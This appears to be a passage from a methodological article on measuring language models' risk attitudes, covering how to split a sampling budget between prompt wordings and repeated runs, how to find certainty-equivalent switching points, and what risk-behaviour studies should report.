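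A model might still have learned about its own tendencies during training. In the steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. So a self-report can reflect how a model chooses, at least when its training has pushed its choices strongly in one direction. The weak correlation between stated intentions and play in the card game provides little reason to assume that ordinary training gives chat models the same self-knowledge about risk.

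## How to sample when answers barely vary

A self-report can be worth measuring even if it predicts behaviour poorly, for example to check whether a model's description of itself changes between versions. Running one prompt thirty times is a bad way to do this, because it doesn't show how wording affects the answer. A small pilot can show whether answers vary more between runs or between wordings, so that the researcher can use the remaining runs where they reduce the error most.

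### Running a pilot

The researcher writes several versions of the question and sends each one two or three times, each time in a new conversation with a different seed, at the temperature planned for the main study. Each version needs at least two runs, because otherwise random variation could be mistaken for an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes this mistake to most studies of prompting.

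With *n* runs of each version, the two variances are:

$$\hat{W} = \text{average of } s_j^2, \qquad \hat{B} = \text{variance of } \bar{y}_j - \frac{\hat{W}}{n}$$

Here $\bar{y}_j$ and $s_j^2$ are the average and the variance of the answers to version *j*. Subtracting $\hat{W}/n$ removes the variance that random sampling adds to the averages. Suppose six versions of the bungee item get the answers 3-3-3, 3-3-4, 4-4-4, 3-3-3, 5-5-5 and 4-4-4. Only the second version varies, with a variance of 0.33, so $\hat{W}$ is 0.33/6, or 0.06. The six averages have a variance of 0.60, and $\hat{B}$ is 0.58. In this example, the variance from wording is therefore about ten times the variance from random sampling.

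A pilot is still useful when no answer changes between runs. In an early test by Zhu, a model graded 20 replies twice and gave the same scores both times. Its reliability across runs was 1.000, but an inaccurate grader that repeated its scores would also get 1.000. Rewording the instructions still produced an informative figure.

The pilot's precision depends more on the number of wordings than on the number of runs. In 200 simulated studies with three wordings each, the middle 90% of Zhu's reliability estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. If wording effects follow a normal distribution and answers hardly vary between runs, the 95% interval for *B* with three wordings runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. Ten wordings narrow it to between half and 3.3 times the estimate. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per programming problem were nearly as good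 as five for estimating how much repetition could help.

The versions must also ask for the same kind of answer. Solomon Messing recommends pilots like this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In his analysis of a multiple-choice test, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many replies before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

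Wording had little effect in that test, and even less in a safety benchmark where models graded other models' replies. In the benchmark, the choice of grading model had the largest effect. Self-report questions have no right answer to keep responses consistent, so researchers shouldn't assume that wording affects those responses as little.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose a new wording costs $c_w$ to write and check, and each run costs $c_r$. A study with *m* wordings and *n* runs of each costs $m(c_w + n c_r)$, and the variance of its average is $(B + W/n)/m$. Multiplying the two cancels *m*:

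$$\text{cost} \times \text{variance} = (c_w + n c_r)\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

This is smallest when:

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_r} \times \frac{W}{B}}$$

Zhou and colleagues give this rule for programming problems, with problems in place of wordings. If a new wording takes as much of the budget as 25 runs, *W* is 0.02 and *B* is 0.5, the rule gives one run per wording. If *W* is 1 instead, it gives about seven.

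The table shows the standard error of the average for a budget equal to the cost of 1,000 runs, with *B* at 0.5:

| Runs per wording | Wordings the budget allows | Standard error if W = 0.02 | Standard error if W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 31 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Using one run per wording when seven would be best raises the standard error by 38%, compared with about 9% for the opposite mistake. A researcher with a rough pilot should therefore choose a few runs per wording over a single one, though thirty is too many whether the best number is one or seven.

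If adding new wordings takes no effort, the formula gives less than one run per wording, which in practice means running each wording once. A language model can write a hundred paraphrases with almost no human effort, but someone still has to check that they mean the same thing, and that check takes most of the effort.

A questionnaire with a fixed set of items needs a small change to the calculation. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance when a researcher samples *M* of a benchmark's *N* items and wants to estimate the average over all *N*:

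$$\text{Var} = \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)\frac{S^2}{M} + \frac{\bar{V}}{M}$$

$S^2$ is the variance between items, and $\bar{V}$ is the average run-to-run variance of an item's estimate. When the researcher asks all 30 DOSPERT items, *M* equals *N* and the first term disappears, so differences between items add no error to the total. The researcher can then use the remaining budget to try different versions of the instructions.

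### Finding the switching point

Better sampling makes the average rating more precise, but even a precise average of 3 out of 7 doesn't measure how much a model would give up to avoid a risk. A series of graded choices can measure this, even if the model gives the same answer each time a choice is repeated.

Suppose a model always takes a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $40, but always takes a sure $45 over the same gamble. Its certainty equivalent must lie between $40 and $45. To compare this with other gambles, economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person's attitude stays the same when every amount grows by the same factor. The value of an amount *x* is then:

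$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

The number *r* is zero for someone who is risk-neutral and positive for someone who is risk-averse. For *r* below 1, the sure amount *c* is worth as much as the gamble when $c^{1-r} = 0.5 \times 100^{1-r}$. Solving for *r* gives:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(100/c)}$$

This is 0.24 at $40 and 0.13 at $45, so the model's *r* is between those values. Asking the $40 question alone, even a thousand times, would show only that *r* is below 0.24.

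If the answers are fixed, the researcher can find the amount at which the model's choice switches by starting with a sure amount in the middle of the range and halving the range after each answer. Seven questions are enough to cover every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $99. One stray answer would send the search the wrong way, so it is worth repeating the two amounts on either side of the switch and testing a few further away.

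Some answers show that the model isn't doing the task properly, such as choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $100, or switching to the sure amount and then back to the gamble as the sure amount rises. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude conditions that fail a check for either error from their overall risk profiles. They also present the options in both orders, because a model that always picks the first option would otherwise seem never to switch.

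### A grid of gambles

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson and colleagues varied both the gamble and the sure amount. They used four average payoffs ($4, $20, $100 and $200) and four standard deviations (15%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the average). For example, a gamble with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of 40% pays $60 or $140 with equal probability.

They report each certainty equivalent as a position between the lower payoff *L* and the higher payoff *H*:

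$$u = \frac{\text{certainty equivalent} - L}{H - L}$$

A risk-neutral model has a position of 0.5, and a risk-averse one is lower. The table gives the results for five models at the four corners of the grid:

| Model | $4, spread 15% | $4, spread 100% | $200, spread 15% | $200, spread 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
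| Claude Opus 5 | 0.435 | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.413 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.386 | 0.402 | 0.346 | 0.342 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.193 | 0.162 |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely vary. They are still much more informative than thirty identical answers to one prompt, because the models' choices did change, and the sure amount at which they switched rose with the average payoff, from about $4 to about $200. Always choosing the higher average would produce that pattern, but a habit of choosing the sure option, the letter A or a favourite number couldn't.

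The models' written explanations support this reading. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average payoff, the share that ignored the story around the gamble rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Most of the older models also calculated the average payoff, but more often based their choice on the story instead.

The positions just below 0.5 don't show that the two models are slightly risk-averse. In the simpler gamble, which pays 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-5.6 chose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but took a sure 10. The fitted certainty equivalent of 9.5 is just the midpoint, and *r* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.13. The model could be exactly risk-neutral and take the sure option in a tie, or it could be mildly risk-averse. Offering a sure 9.5 or 9.9 tokens would help distinguish these possibilities, but repeating the offers of 9 and 10 would not.

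Summarizing a model by one value of *r*, its relative risk aversion, can be misleading. GLM-5.2 valued an even chance of $8 or nothing at about $2.75, which gives an *r* of 0.35, but it valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $65, which gives 0.62. Mikaelson and colleagues avoid fitting a single formula across gambles because *r* can vary in this way.

Answers that barely vary across a grid of conditions may still vary under conditions outside it. In a separate test of gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the lowest stakes, but at the highest its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the average payoff. It also became cautious when the gamble was about a teachers' pension fund. Claude Opus 5 valued a gamble averaging 10 tokens at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a human.

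### Similar bids for different reasons

A certainty equivalent from a single gamble can also make models look more alike than they are. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average payoff (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the average is infinite. Yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

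Most models also named small amounts. At temperature 0.7, with 30 runs per model, 26 of the 28 typically made a finite bid, and the median was $10. At temperature 0, with ten runs, 25 did, and the median was $20. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the models share a human-like caution.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the average payoff $21. At temperature 0.7, they classed 26 models as following that calculation. Yet the limited game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. Given the median bid of $10 for the original game, at least 11 models must have offered more for the worse game. These models seem to have used the average payoff when it was finite and chosen a modest-sounding bid when it was infinite.

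Other changes to the prompt revealed further differences between the models. When the prompt gave them $100 or $10,000 to spend, five models bid somewhat more with the larger sum, as people tend to. Ten hardly changed their bids or changed them inconsistently, and the researchers classed 13 as bidding all or nearly all they had. When the prompt assigned a low-, middle- or high-income job, only four to six models, depending on the temperature, raised their bids with each step in income.

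The classification relies on the researchers' own rules for what counts as human-like, which they based on earlier studies rather than on people's responses to the same prompts. The jump from $10 to $21 doesn't depend on those rules. Changing one condition exposed an inconsistency that repeating the original game could not have shown, however many times it was run.

### Raising the temperature or adding personas

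When a model keeps giving the same answer, raising the temperature adds no new information about its attitude, because temperature only rescales the scores the model has already computed. It may make the answers vary, but some models' answers stay fixed even at temperature 2.

There is one good use for it. If the answer is a single token and the service hides the probabilities, a high temperature makes rare answers common enough to count. For two candidate answers, the odds at temperature 1 follow from the odds at temperature *T*:

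$$\text{odds}_1 = (\text{odds}_T)^T$$

With a score gap of 8, the less likely answer appears about once in 3,000 runs at temperature 1, but once in 56 at temperature 2. A thousand runs at temperature 2 would contain about 18 such answers, enough for a rough estimate of the gap. The researcher should then convert the result back to temperature 1 rather than report the temperature 2 average as the model's normal answer. The conversion fails for models that reason before answering, because temperature changes the reasoning too.

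Asking a model to answer as different personas produces more varied answers, but the variation may reflect the personas rather than the model's own preferences. If a model rates bungee jumping at 2 as a cautious accountant and at 6 as a stunt performer, its answers show that it knows how such people talk. Averaging over a hundred personas estimates the average rating for those characters, which depends on which ones the researcher chose.

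Giving the model a persona can still test the questionnaire. If a model told to be extremely cautious gives the same ratings as before, the questionnaire may be unable to detect caution in that model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides materials for a related method, covering 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each item offers an action that meets the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for another reason. The item is meant to separate two neighbouring levels of the scale, so a model's level is the point where its choices switch.

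To use the items, researchers push a model to different levels with system prompts and check which choices change. The items are still rough. When GPT-5.1 judged them without seeing the intended levels, it matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues have not yet measured any model with the new battery.

Telling a model to imagine it is human may have less effect than giving it a detailed character. In the St. Petersburg study, adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt at temperature 0 moved 23 of 112 response patterns closer to human behaviour and left 73 non-human patterns unchanged.

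### Repeated runs of longer tasks

The other alternative is to observe what the model does in a task with many steps, such as managing a portfolio with real tools. Repetition is much more useful here. If a model has a 98% chance of taking its usual action at each of 50 steps, it does so at every step in only 36% of runs. One unusual action, such as editing a file or making a trade, can also change the model's later inputs and make the runs differ further. A model could rate its caution at 3 in every conversation and still finish the same task in very different ways.

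Even a single decision can vary if the model reasons at length first. Mikaelson and colleagues publish two replies by Claude Opus 5 to the pension fund scenario. In both runs, the choice was between a sure 5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The model chose the sure return in one run and the gamble in the other. Both times, it calculated that the gamble would leave more money on average after ten years, then adjusted for risk aversion.

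In the first reply, the model applied an *r* of about 5 and found the sure return better. In the second, it claimed that the gamble was still worth 5.9% a year at an *r* of 10, which is correct only for one year's growth. When applied to the fund's value after ten years, the same formula gives about 2.8%, well below the sure 5%. The decision depended on which calculation the model happened to write down, and a one-digit questionnaire answer would not reveal this.

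For longer tasks, the unit of analysis should be the whole run, because the steps within it depend on each other. Detecting rare outcomes takes many runs. If a model does something reckless in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will miss it. The allocation rule also leads to more repeats here, because a new task is expensive to build and outcomes vary more. If a task costs as much as 100 runs and *W* is three times *B*, the rule gives about 17 runs per task.

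Repeating a few tasks still can't replace sampling a range of tasks. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which models complete tasks on the command line. The published margins of error counted only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When he also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model to its tools, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

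### What a study should report

Individual answers to the same prompt can change between runs even when the total score barely moves. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one model grades the replies of others. Rerunning it unchanged moved the total by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. If a new wording changed 25% of outcomes in such a test, most of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

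Refusals can also depend on the order of the options. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one scenario about its own autonomy in 89% of calls when the gamble came first and in 1% when the sure option came first. Leaving out refusals would hide one of the largest order effects in the study.

A study of a model's self-reports or choices should therefore give:

- the exact prompts, model version, dates, temperature, seeds and reasoning setting
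- the number of items, wordings and runs, with refusals and unusable replies counted for each option order
- the share of items on which every run gave the same answer, next to the number of runs
- the within-prompt and between-prompt variances, and a margin of error that doesn't treat repeated runs as independent
- the two amounts on either side of each switching point, and any cases where the model switched back
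- an unchanged repeat to compare with every change of wording, order or format
- for longer tasks, how often each outcome occurred and in how many complete runs
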